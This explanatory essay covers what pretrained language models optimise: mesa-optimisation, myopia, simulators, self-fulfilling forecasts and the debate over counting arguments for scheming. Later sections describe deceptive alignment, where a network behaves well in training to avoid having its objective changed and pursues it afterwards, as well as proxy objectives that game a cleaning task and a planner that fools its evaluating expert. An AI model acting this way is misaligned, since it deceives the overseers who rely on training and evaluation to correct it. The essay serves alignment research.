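Both rules predict the final letter of every training line, so their training loss is the same. Their predictions differ only on strings like the last one.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings. All reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like the training ones. On 1,000 new strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, some followed the counting rule and others came close to the nesting rule. Another 18 networks judged a string by its first bracket alone. That rule would misclassify many of the training strings, so these networks must have been using something else on them.

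Depth, weight decay and chance all affected which rule the networks learned. One-layer networks never learned nesting, while two-layer ones tended towards it. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, favoured counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in networks with two. In the most extreme cases, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training examples moved accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

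Those networks were classifiers, but Li and colleagues found a similar split among 79 models that generate text token by token. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples in which the first auxiliary verb was always the main one, so they could have learned to move either the first auxiliary or the main one. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does", so the two rules produce different questions. All 79 models had perfect accuracy on sentences like the training examples and differed essentially only in their random seeds, yet some followed one rule and some the other. Good performance in training likewise leaves open which goals a network might acquire, and this is the source of the worry about mesa-optimisers.

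Looking inside a network can supply information that the loss doesn't. Of the two- and three-layer bracket networks with an attention pattern that tracked nesting on familiar strings, 96% rejected most of the badly nested new strings. The pattern wasn't always the cause, since removing one version of it made networks follow the nesting rule more closely.

### What decides between the solutions

Real training also stops before it reaches the minimum. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on the Mess3 source for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had, and subtracted the ideal predictor's loss from theirs to get the avoidable loss. The avoidable loss kept shrinking but never reached zero. The error in the networks' beliefs shrank too, though this is only a correlation. In a single run of 100 million steps, the belief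 error eventually rose again and then seemed to level off. A transformer of finite size can't express the exact Bayesian beliefs, so that network may have been settling on a nearby approximation that it could express.

A network's architecture influences which approximation it finds. Bayesian updating calculates each belief from the one before, whereas an attention layer processes all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer approximates Bayesian updating under this constraint. Its attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, as if the tokens didn't interact. In one version of Mess3, the weight on a token falls to 55% of its previous value with each further step back. The rest of the layer then turns the sum into something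 close to the full Bayesian beliefs.

The order in which a network learns things can also matter. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream drawn from 432 possible tokens. Tracking all combinations of hidden states together would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 10. The networks used about 11. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate tracking less accurate because the beliefs about the five processes become correlated. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and added more only later, if at all.

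The researchers interpret this as a built-in preference for splitting the world into parts, even when doing so makes the network somewhat less accurate. Alternatively, tracking the parts separately may just be the quickest way to reduce the loss early in training. Recurrent networks showed a similar tendency, so it probably isn't specific to transformers. Either way, a developer who stopped training early would get a different internal model of the same data than one who kept going.

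There is a mathematical account of why a worse but simpler solution can win for a while. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, draw on a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights. With n training examples, the inference favours the region of weights with the lowest value of:

n × loss + λ × ln n

Here λ measures the complexity of the solution, and smaller terms are left out. Suppose one solution has a loss that is 0.01 nats per example higher than another's but a λ that is 10 lower. At 1,000 examples, its loss term is 10 higher and its complexity term is 69 lower, so it is more probable under Bayesian inference. At 100,000 examples, its loss term is 1,000 higher and its complexity term is only 115 lower, so the more accurate solution is more probable. The switch happens at about 9,100 examples. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference,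 and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the weights it finds needn't be the most probable ones, although they consider the theory a useful guide to how networks develop.

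## Whether a pretrained model pursues low loss

Reading (c) of "it only minimises its loss" was that the network pursues low loss as a goal. If a language model had this goal, we would expect it to steer its own writing towards text that is easy to predict, perhaps by counting upwards or repeating one word for ever. A small example shows when doing so would lower its loss.

Suppose a passage continues with A or B equally often. After A the next token is always the same, while after B it is equally likely to be any of eight tokens. A model that predicts these probabilities accurately has an expected loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on the first token. On the second token, its loss is zero after A and ln 8, or 2.08 nats, after B, which averages 1.04 nats. The total expected loss is 1.73 nats.

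Now suppose the model shifts its odds to 90/10 because A leads to easier text. The training text still continues with B half the time, so the average loss on the first token is −0.5 ln 0.9 − 0.5 ln 0.1, or 1.20 nats, and the loss on the second still averages 1.04. The total rises to 2.24, and gradient descent will push the odds back towards 50/50.

The result is very different if we score the model on text it writes itself. With odds of 90/10, it writes A nine times out of ten, so it rarely has to make the eight-way guess.

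| Probability of A | Expected loss on fixed training text | Expected loss on the model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 0.53 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0 |

What matters is whether the model's outputs affect the text that determines its score. In pretraining they don't. The text already exists, and the program feeds in the true next token whatever the model favoured. (Training on reward is different, because there the model writes the attempts that the grader scores.)

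So pretraining doesn't push a model towards steering, but this doesn't prove that no pretrained model would steer. A network that pursued low loss, and modelled the training text as fixed, would output its best probability estimates throughout training. It might start favouring A only when it began generating text.

### What models do with their own text

A model's expected log-loss on its own text is the entropy of that text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured this entropy for pretrained models with roughly half a billion to 70 billion weights. They gave each model the openings of Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to coding problems, and let it write up to 1,024 tokens.

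The models' text became harder to predict as it went on, while their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly with length. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported this rise in entropy for GPT-2 and an older kind of network. The usual explanation is that the model occasionally writes an odd token, then has to continue from a passage unlike anything in its training text, and so writes something odder still. Larger models were hardly better at avoiding this on prose, though they did improve on code.

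Cao and colleagues weren't testing for loss-seeking, but their result is the opposite of what steering towards easily predicted text would produce. The accumulating errors could still hide a weak preference for such text. A sharper test would check whether the model too often writes tokens that are rare in the training text but lead to very predictable passages.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered the entropy of the models' output, and in the largest models the entropy fell below the loss on human text. Lowering the temperature also reduces entropy, without changing the weights, and both methods made the models worse at predicting human text. Low entropy alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is steering toward low loss.

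### Thinking ahead without steering

A model that never steers the text may still do a lot of computation that helps it predict later tokens. Discussions of "myopia" in language models often confuse steering with this kind of computation, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2023), distinguishes the two.

A model can predict later text to help it predict the present token. After "The animal in the cage is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the animal's name, so a good predictor has to work out the animal first. Similarly, predicting a strong chess player's next move requires working out the moves that might follow. In both cases, looking ahead improves the current prediction, so the model sacrifices no accuracy on it.

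A model can also trade some accuracy on the next token for better predictions of later ones, so in this sense pretraining isn't myopic, even though it scores one token at a time. Backpropagation follows the attention connections backwards, so a loss on the twentieth token can change what the network computes at the first. If the network has limited capacity, computation that helps predict the twentieth token may leave less for predicting the second.

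Neither of these gives the model a reason to change its *predictions* so that easier text follows. In a comment under janus's post, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld illustrates the difference with Fibonacci numbers. Suppose one part of a model predicts the tenth number, 55, and a weaker part has to predict the eleventh, 89. The first part could help by answering "55.0000000000034", which includes the ninth number, 34, so that the weaker part only has to add. Training won't produce this trick, because the weaker part receives the true "55" from the training text instead of the first part's answer, and the extra digits only make that answer wrong.

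### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) examines how much accuracy models give up for the sake of later tokens. It compares two explanations for why later tokens can often be predicted from a network's internal state. In pre-caching, the network computes something that is useless for the current token because it will help later. With breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps now, which also happens to be useful later.

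Myopic training separates computation that a model learns because it helps later predictions from computation that helps them only incidentally. It removes the part of each gradient that comes from losses at later positions, so the weights never change merely because a computation at one position helped a later prediction. Later positions can still use information from earlier ones, but only "breadcrumbs", the information that earlier positions computed for their own predictions. The difference in loss between a myopic network and an ordinary one is called the myopia gap.

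They first built a task that makes pre-caching worthwhile. Each position receives a random number x and a switch. When the switch is off, the network only has to repeat x. When it is on, the network has to give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it does better if it computes each sine when its number arrives and stores the result.

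In one version the switch was on only 1% of the time, so any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. The ordinary network computed the sines anyway. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

The gap was much smaller for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary network reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, a gap of 0.12. A network that couldn't see earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network got about 94% of the benefit of context from breadcrumbs alone.

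The myopia gap measures how much pre-caching helps overall. To estimate how much it worsens the prediction at the current token, the researchers trained another network that took its information about earlier tokens from the finished ordinary network, so its own computation only had to serve the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that pre-caching raises the ordinary network's loss at the current token by only about 0.02 nats.

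Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, using both ordinary and myopic training. The benefit of pre-caching grew with model size until it was no longer negligible. These models had started with ordinary pretraining, so the myopic versions had to unlearn existing behaviour, which makes the comparison less clean than the one with GPT-2. janus reports the same trend in informal experiments on models of 117 million to 1.5 billion weights trained from scratch, but gives no figures.

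Later work suggests the size of the gap depends heavily on the setting. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it, six times the gap for GPT-2. The myopic models still learned parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well as the others. Pre-caching seemed to matter more for representing a broader feature, how far into a story the model was.

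Rofin and colleagues also describe a possibility besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it may carry out a computation that is useful at some positions at others where it isn't. In a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, they looked at squares that made no difference to the next legal move. The network kept track of these squares too, although less accurately than the others. Pre-caching and shared weights both contributed to this tracking, while the loss on the next move had no detectable effect.

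Their results for Google's Gemma 2, a larger model, favour the breadcrumbs explanation of look-ahead. They removed internal features one at a time and measured whether this mostly changed the next prediction or later ones. If look-ahead came from pre-caching, the features that mostly affected later predictions should have been the most useful for reading off tokens several steps ahead, but these features were less useful than the rest.

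How far ahead a network prepares also varies by task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a network's computation on a prompt reveals about the tokens it later generates. On one artificial task, this amount fell steadily for tokens further ahead, while on path-finding problems it stayed comparatively high.

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the two jobs compete. Its redesigned transformer takes an extra step after each token, so that one step mainly stores information for later and the other makes the prediction. This lowered the loss at all five sizes tested, by 0.042 nats at 53 million weights and 0.068 at 1.7 billion. Some of the gain came from the extra computation, but the loss was still about 0.02 nats lower at every size than in a version that took the same extra step with both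 jobs still combined.

So an ordinary transformer does seem to sacrifice a little accuracy on its current prediction, which is probably what one should expect from a network trained to lower its total loss over a passage. This isn't evidence for reading (c), because the trade-off happens in the network's internal computation, and the network still outputs its best estimates of the odds for A and B.

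### Simulators and the characters they simulate

If a pretrained model doesn't pursue low loss, we still need to explain why its text can look so purposeful. A model can write a smuggler who plans a route, bribes an official and changes the plan when a border closes, and then write the official just as convincingly.

On the simulator view, the network is a bit like the laws of physics for text. It supplies a rule for how a passage tends to continue, and generating text applies that rule one token at a time. The characters in the text, often called simulacra, may have goals, but those goals aren't the network's. If a smuggler in a story wants to escape but such stories usually end in arrest, the model will tend to write the arrest. According to janus, a model that predicts power-seeking people will produce actions aimed at gaining power for the simulated person, not for the simulator.

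The view fits untuned models fairly well, including Piper's copy of GPT-2, which continued a question instead of answering it. It also explains why the same weights can appear to have opposite goals under different prompts.

Some people describe the model as an agent that wants only to play its roles well. Such an agent might be expected to choose easier roles when it could, or to resist being switched off mid-scene. Defenders of the simulator view see no sign of this, and think the actor behind the characters is an extra hypothesis that explains nothing. The rising entropy of generated text is at least consistent with their position.

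Critics often argue that networks probably don't predict text by simulating whatever produced it. For instance, simulating the author of Yudkowsky's list of primes wouldn't help a network factor the product. Defenders reply that they meant that generating text is itself a simulation, in which the state is the text so far and the network supplies the rule for changing it, not that the network contains a small model of the author or of the Earth.

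I think this reply works — but at a price.

 It makes the view a description of the text that comes out, and leaves open what the network does to produce each prediction.

The view also assumes that the network learned honest prediction and nothing else. Low loss doesn't guarantee this, just as it didn't determine which rule the bracket networks learned. janus accepts that training can produce a network that steers even when the objective gives it no reason to. Another critic doubts that prediction itself makes models behave like simulators, and attributes this behaviour to the scoring of single tokens. If a model had to reason at length before each scored prediction, it might develop general methods for solving problems and look much more like an agent.

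Even if the simulator view is right, it only weakly supports the conclusion that language models have no aims. The laws of physics have no aims, but the people they govern do. Once software acts on a character's words, the character's plans have effects whether or not the network shares them. Post-training also makes one character, the helpful assistant, appear in almost every conversation, so the distinction between the network and the character matters less to a user than it did with GPT-2.

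### When a model's outputs come back

The argument that pretraining does not encourage steering assumes that the training text is fixed. This is less true than it was, because developers collect published text that models wrote to train later models, or generate documents specifically for training. janus argues that this partly undermines the assumption that a model's outputs don't affect its training text, but considers the implications unclear.

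The example with A and B illustrates part of what happens when models train on text written by earlier models. Suppose half of the next training text comes from people, who write A and B equally often, and half comes from a model that writes A 90% of the time. A then makes up 70% of the mixture, and a new model trained on it learns 70/30 odds. If that model supplies half of the following mixture, the odds become 60/40, then 55/45, and they continue to approach 50/50. With no human text, the odds would stay at 90/10 on average, and nothing would push them higher.

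A model that pursued low loss on the mixture, and anticipated the effect of its own writing, would choose odds close to 90/10. At 90/10 its expected loss over the two tokens is 1.39 nats, compared with 1.73 at 50/50. Steering can therefore lower the loss when outputs are fed back, but ordinary gradient descent doesn't optimise for this effect, because it treats each batch of text as given.

Other training methods can teach a model to make its later targets easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a test in which a program predicts two random numbers in each round, both averaging zero. The best prediction is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round, so a worse prediction now makes a later target easier to predict.

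Programs trained by plain gradient descent almost never made the bad prediction. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad prediction. In a simulated news service, the same method made a recommender more accurate, but the recommender also changed its users' interests faster and further.

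The program in the first test is far too simple for anyone to think it wants easy targets. Selection among copies was enough to produce its behaviour. Something similar could happen if developers chose between language models by their scores on text those models had influenced, although these experiments didn't involve language models.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

A forecast can also change the event it is about. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecasts p, the actual probability becomes:

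p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts of the chance of a bank run are self-fulfilling, meaning that publishing them makes them accurate: 10%, 60% and 90%. If training repeatedly adjusts the forecast towards what happened, a forecast that starts below 60% will settle at 10%, and one that starts above 60% will settle at 90%. The AI can end up predicting a bank run that its own forecast helps to cause, without aiming at anything.

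An AI that chose its forecast to minimise expected log-loss would go further and predict about 97%, although the probability of a run after that forecast is only about 94%. The slightly dishonest forecast scores better because it makes the outcome more certain. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. They also show that several ordinary learning procedures, including repeated gradient descent, lead to forecasts that are self-fulfilling or nearly so.

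*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a language model asked to predict a future that contains its own prediction, which can therefore affect the outcome. If the model searches for a self-fulfilling prediction and optimises only for the accuracy of that one prediction, it still has an incentive to choose futures in which the outcome is close to certain. The argument doesn't assume that models generally try to maximise their accuracy.

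It also requires the model to recognise that the text it predicts depends on its own output. janus reports that larger untuned models often come to treat a passage as written by a language model, perhaps because generated text drifts away from human text in recognisable ways. One reader doubted this and asked for examples, and another had seen the same thing but couldn't share the outputs. Even if the observation is right, recognising generated text doesn't show that a model chooses words for their effect on later loss.

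### The active-inference argument

Active inference is a theory of the brain in which an organism reduces its prediction errors by revising its expectations or acting to make them come true. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold may revise the expectation or put on a coat.

Some writers argue that language models are already partway to working like this. A model's text changes the world because people read, repeat and publish it. The model mostly lacks a way to perceive the results, since its weights stay fixed until the next training run. More frequent training and access to current web pages would shorten this delay and, on this argument, models would increasingly change the world to match their predictions.

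Suppose a model produces an unusually clear explanation of a formula. Students copy it into blogs and papers, which end up in the next training set. If a new model tends to explain the formula the same way, that tendency will help it predict those pages, so training will strengthen the tendency. The explanation has spread partly because an earlier model produced it.

This is plausible, but the argument offers only a mechanism, without measurements. The mechanism also favours text that people choose to repeat, which isn't necessarily easy to predict. And because it doesn't require the model to have a goal, finding such a loop in practice wouldn't show that the model pursues low loss.

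## Mesa-optimisation: a trained network with an objective of its own

There is little evidence that pretrained models pursue low loss, but training might produce a network with some other aim that nobody specified and that is not in the loss function. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the standard terms for this possibility in 2019.

The base optimiser is the process that searches for a good network, and the base objective is the score it uses. In pretraining, the base optimiser is gradient descent and the base objective is low log-loss. The resulting network is a mesa-optimiser if it runs a search of its own, guided by its mesa-objective. "Mesa" comes from the Greek for "below" and was chosen as the opposite of "meta". Developers write the base objective into the training program, but nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever the weights happen to encode. A mesa-optimiser keeps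 using its mesa-objective after training, when the base objective has no further effect on what the network does.

The base objective may differ from what the developers intended, which is the outer alignment problem, or the mesa-objective may differ from the base objective, which is the inner alignment problem. Solving only the inner problem isn't enough, because a language model whose mesa-objective matched its pretraining objective of low log-loss could still be useless.

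The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to a trained network that runs an optimisation algorithm, not to a separate agent inside the network. A mesa-optimiser's objective is not necessarily wrong. Hubinger and colleagues call the network robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective in every situation, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but differ elsewhere.

The argument for worrying about pseudo-aligned networks has four steps:

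1. Varied tasks favour networks that search at run time over networks that rely on stored answers.
2. A search procedure is a compact way to encode complicated behaviour, and training tends to favour compact solutions.
3. Training scores a network's outputs and not the objective behind them.
4. An objective that agrees with the base objective only in training can therefore survive training.

Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and didn't think the systems of 2019 included dangerous mesa-optimisers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judges most current language models "pretty well aligned", but doesn't think this solves the underlying problem.

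### Varied tasks and search at run time

A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, but chess has far too many positions for that. The best chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues knew of combined a trained network with a tree search written by people. They thought a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like one.

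Their more general argument treats optimisation as a budget measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training can spend its bits on tuning the network's behaviour for each situation. It can also spend them on building a network that does its own searching in whatever situation it meets. The best amount of searching is:

x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x)) / N + x

Here P is the number of bits that training can supply, and N is the number of different situations. The network does x bits of searching each time it runs, and training uses f(x) bits to build a network that can do this. Training uses the remaining P − f(x) bits for tuning and has to divide them among all N situations, while the network can apply all x bits of its search to the situation it is in.

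Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified, so suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². The slope of the total is 1 − 2x/N, which reaches zero when x = N/2. Because f(x) can't exceed the training budget P, x can't exceed 100.

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
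| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With two situations, searching adds half a bit to a total of 5,000 bits. With 200 situations, the best network relies entirely on searching, and the total is twice what tuning alone could achieve.

The model makes some strong assumptions. It treats a bit of tuning and a bit of searching as equally useful, and it assumes that training finds the best division between them. It also assumes that building a searcher takes the same effort however many situations there are, on the grounds that search is much the same algorithm everywhere. The most doubtful assumption is that every situation requires completely different behaviour. What a network learns from one chess opening helps with many others, so each bit of tuning improves behaviour in more situations than the formula assumes, and search has less of an advantage.

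The formula also leaves out running time, although Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a network can do only a limited amount of search. They point out that developers of many models use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which generally favours stored heuristics over search. A penalty on running time should favour heuristics further. They conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimiser.

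This is a good reason not to expect long searches within a single forward pass, because the pass has a fixed number of layers. It is a weaker reason when a network can save intermediate results and return to them, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. A drawback of time limits is that, if a network searches anyway, they favour objectives that are quick to check, which may be crude substitutes for the base objective.

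### Whether gradient descent can find a search procedure

Suppose a network has to produce a path through a single long maze. A route with 2,000 left-or-right turns takes 2,000 bits to write down, whereas a general procedure for solving mazes stays the same length however long the maze is. A training process that strongly favoured short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze.

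Hubinger and colleagues expect nearly all training methods to have some bias towards simplicity. Some methods penalise large weights, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. Training a network to predict people might favour search too, because people often plan, and a network that can reason about their planning might reuse the same machinery to plan for itself. This applies directly to language models, since people wrote most of their training text.

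*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished post, objects to the 2019 argument because a procedure that is short in a programming language may not be short in a neural network. A programmer can write the body of a loop once and have the computer repeat it. A transformer uses each layer's weights at only one stage of a forward pass, so evaluating ten plans in succession would require the same evaluation procedure in ten places. Search then loses much of its advantage in compactness.

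The author at first abandoned the draft, believing that an experiment had refuted its thesis by finding a variant of gradient descent inside simplified one-layer transformers. The author later decided that such a special case didn't show that training easily finds looping algorithms in general. That seems fair, but the objection applies mainly to searches with many successive steps. A network could compare several options in parallel, or repeat a step a few times in successive layers. It also reuses the same weights for every token it writes.

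Gradient descent may also be unable to reach a search procedure. Each update makes small changes that improve the current network, so training may not find a useful algorithm if a half-built version of it makes the network worse. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. They suggest that a network might need a significant part of a search algorithm before searching improved its performance.

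We can partly represent this in the toy model by adding a fixed number of bits for any search. If searching requires 4,000 bits on top of x², it is worthwhile only when there are at least 127 situations. Even then, we can use the model only to identify the best finished network, not to determine whether a series of small improvements leads there.

The unfinished post goes further and argues that gradient descent has no tendency to build structures whose parts are useful only in combination. This is probably too strong. Backpropagation calculates each slope as though the other weights were fixed, but gradient descent changes all the weights together and the slopes are recalculated after every step, so parts can develop alongside each other. Only bracket networks with more than one layer learned the nesting rule, which suggests that training can produce layers that work together. Experiments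 on trained networks are needed to find out whether it also builds searches.

### Objectives that agree only in training

Suppose training does produce a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues describe the relation between the two objectives with a pair of maximisations, one inside the other:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ stands for the weights, π for a policy (a rule for choosing outputs), and E for an average over situations. In the first line, training picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective, O_base. In the second, a network with weights θ picks the policy that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. Neither line compares O_mesa with O_base, and training affects O_mesa only through the behaviour that O_mesa produces.

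For example, suppose that developers train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. An agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things will behave identically and get the same score. If the developers then use a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, one agent will go to the door and the other to the object. The second agent finds its way around just as skilfully, but to the wrong place. (It is also possible that an agent would simply fail in the new maze.)

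In that case the training data couldn't have settled the matter. Sometimes the data could, but training still doesn't use the information. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that nothing else does. The developers reward an agent when the lamp is on. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp and not the button. But an agent that pursues button presses and one that pursues lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so training doesn't favour either.

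Pretraining leaves a similar ambiguity, since aiming to predict accurately and aiming for low loss lead to the same outputs as long as the text is fixed.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three ways for a network to be pseudo-aligned. In one of these, proxy alignment, the network pursues an objective that correlates with the base objective in training. In their examples, a cleaning robot might aim to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible, which keeps the room clean until the robot discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another might aim to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, which also keeps the room clean until the robot finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

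In approximate alignment, the network has roughly the right objective but can't represent it exactly. In suboptimality alignment, the network does well only because it makes a mistake. For example, a robot might have the objective of minimising the amount of stuff in the world, and wrongly believe that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. It will be a good cleaner until it learns that the dirt still exists.

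The most worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well in training because it expects this to protect its own objective. Scott Alexander's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) imagines a robot that has learned to throw strawberries at the brightest object, which in training was a metal bucket. If the robot runs on reflexes, a test at night beside a streetlight will expose the problem, and its developers can correct it. A robot that understood its situation might use the bucket during the test to avoid having its objective changed, then aim for streetlights later. According to Hubinger and colleagues, deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end. They give a simple example with five runs, in which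 training can change the network only after the first run and after the second. A network that pursues its own objective immediately achieves it once before training replaces that objective. If it cooperates for the first two runs, it can achieve its objective in the remaining three.

### The dispute over counting arguments

So far the argument shows that a mismatched objective could survive training, but not that this is likely. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when the training data fit many objectives, far more of those objectives will be pseudo-aligned than robustly aligned, so most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a similar argument about AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate such a plan, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs a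 fairly specific goal to get high reward.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) responds with a parody of the counting argument, in which a network is trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all 992 examples is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Nearly all of them give wrong answers to new problems. By the logic of the counting argument, training should almost always produce a network that has memorised its examples and can't add, but in practice networks do learn to add.

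Networks can represent functions that fit their training data but do badly on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to behave this way. These networks had nearly perfect accuracy on their training data and less than 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't use the number of possibilities to infer what training will select. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

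Defenders of counting arguments reply that the parody counts functions, when it should count the programs or weight settings that produce them. Suppose a program has room for 1,000 bits. If the rule for addition takes up 100 of them, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 programs contain the rule. If a table of memorised answers takes up 600 bits, only 2^400 programs contain the table. Counting programs therefore favours the general rule by a factor of 2^500. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", since every bit that a solution saves doubles the number of ways to implement it.

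This answers the parody, because the corrected count predicts that networks will generalise. Byrnes thinks this count still favours bad goals, because "be helpful" takes more bits to specify than "pursue whatever goal is stored here", and a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its stored goal was. But the reply now also assumes that the network stores its goal separately from the rest of its workings and can already scheme. Byrnes accepts that if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence.

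Belrose and Pope reject the first assumption because a general planner that could serve any goal takes a lot of resources, and a network can usually do better by specialising. They also doubt that an explicit objective inside a system has to be the system's goal. Suppose a hospital's software has a language model write many plans for an operation, estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit for each, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. Belrose and Pope argue that it wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers, because nothing in the lawsuit data would give that plan an extreme score.

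The example shows that a system can have both search and an explicit objective without coherently pursuing a goal, and Hubinger and colleagues had already conceded that search might not be sufficient. It is less reassuring about safety in general, since a hospital that never operates is also a serious failure. It also provides little evidence about a system that has learned to plan over long periods and understand its own situation.

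A more modest reply is that the success of deep learning shows that training favours certain kinds of solution over memorisation, but not whether it favours honest networks over scheming ones. A schemer hasn't memorised its training data but pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, so evidence against memorisation isn't direct evidence against scheming.

The debate continued two years later in *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), which compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The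 question has no answer until we specify how to choose the chord. Similarly, the share of goals that are friendly depends on how we list the goals.

One reader objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share under almost any reasonable way of counting. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", and argued that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet it isn't hard for a selection process to favour legs. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train real systems.

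That seems about right, and experiments on trained networks give better evidence than either side's counting. The bracket networks had nearly the same accuracy in training but learned different rules, so a mismatch can survive in practice. But it may be easy to correct. Hubinger and colleagues worried that developers would have to include a counterexample for every simpler rival to the intended objective, and an objective that takes 20 bits to describe has about a million shorter rivals. Yet when a game-playing agent had learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels was enough to correct it. That result doesn't show what would happen with a network that understood why the developers had moved the coin.

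### Objections to the inner and outer split

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner argues that the division itself misleads people. He criticises a particular strategy, in which developers write down an objective that captures what they want, train with it, and try to get the network to pursue exactly that objective.

Suppose we want an AI system to make diamonds, and we score each of its plans by how many diamonds an expert expects the plan to produce. If inner alignment succeeds perfectly, the system pursues high scores from the expert rather than diamonds, so it will prefer a plan that fools the expert into expecting a huge number of diamonds, if there is one. The developers then have to make the expert impossible to fool, while their system looks for ways to fool the expert. Turner thinks it would be wiser to build a system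 that bases its decisions on diamonds.

In Turner's view, a loss function shapes a network as a chisel shapes a statue, and it needn't resemble the result. When developers reward a robot for putting away rubbish, the update strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. It doesn't insert the reward into the robot as a goal. Gradient descent fits this description well, since no step in its update rule copies the loss into the network.

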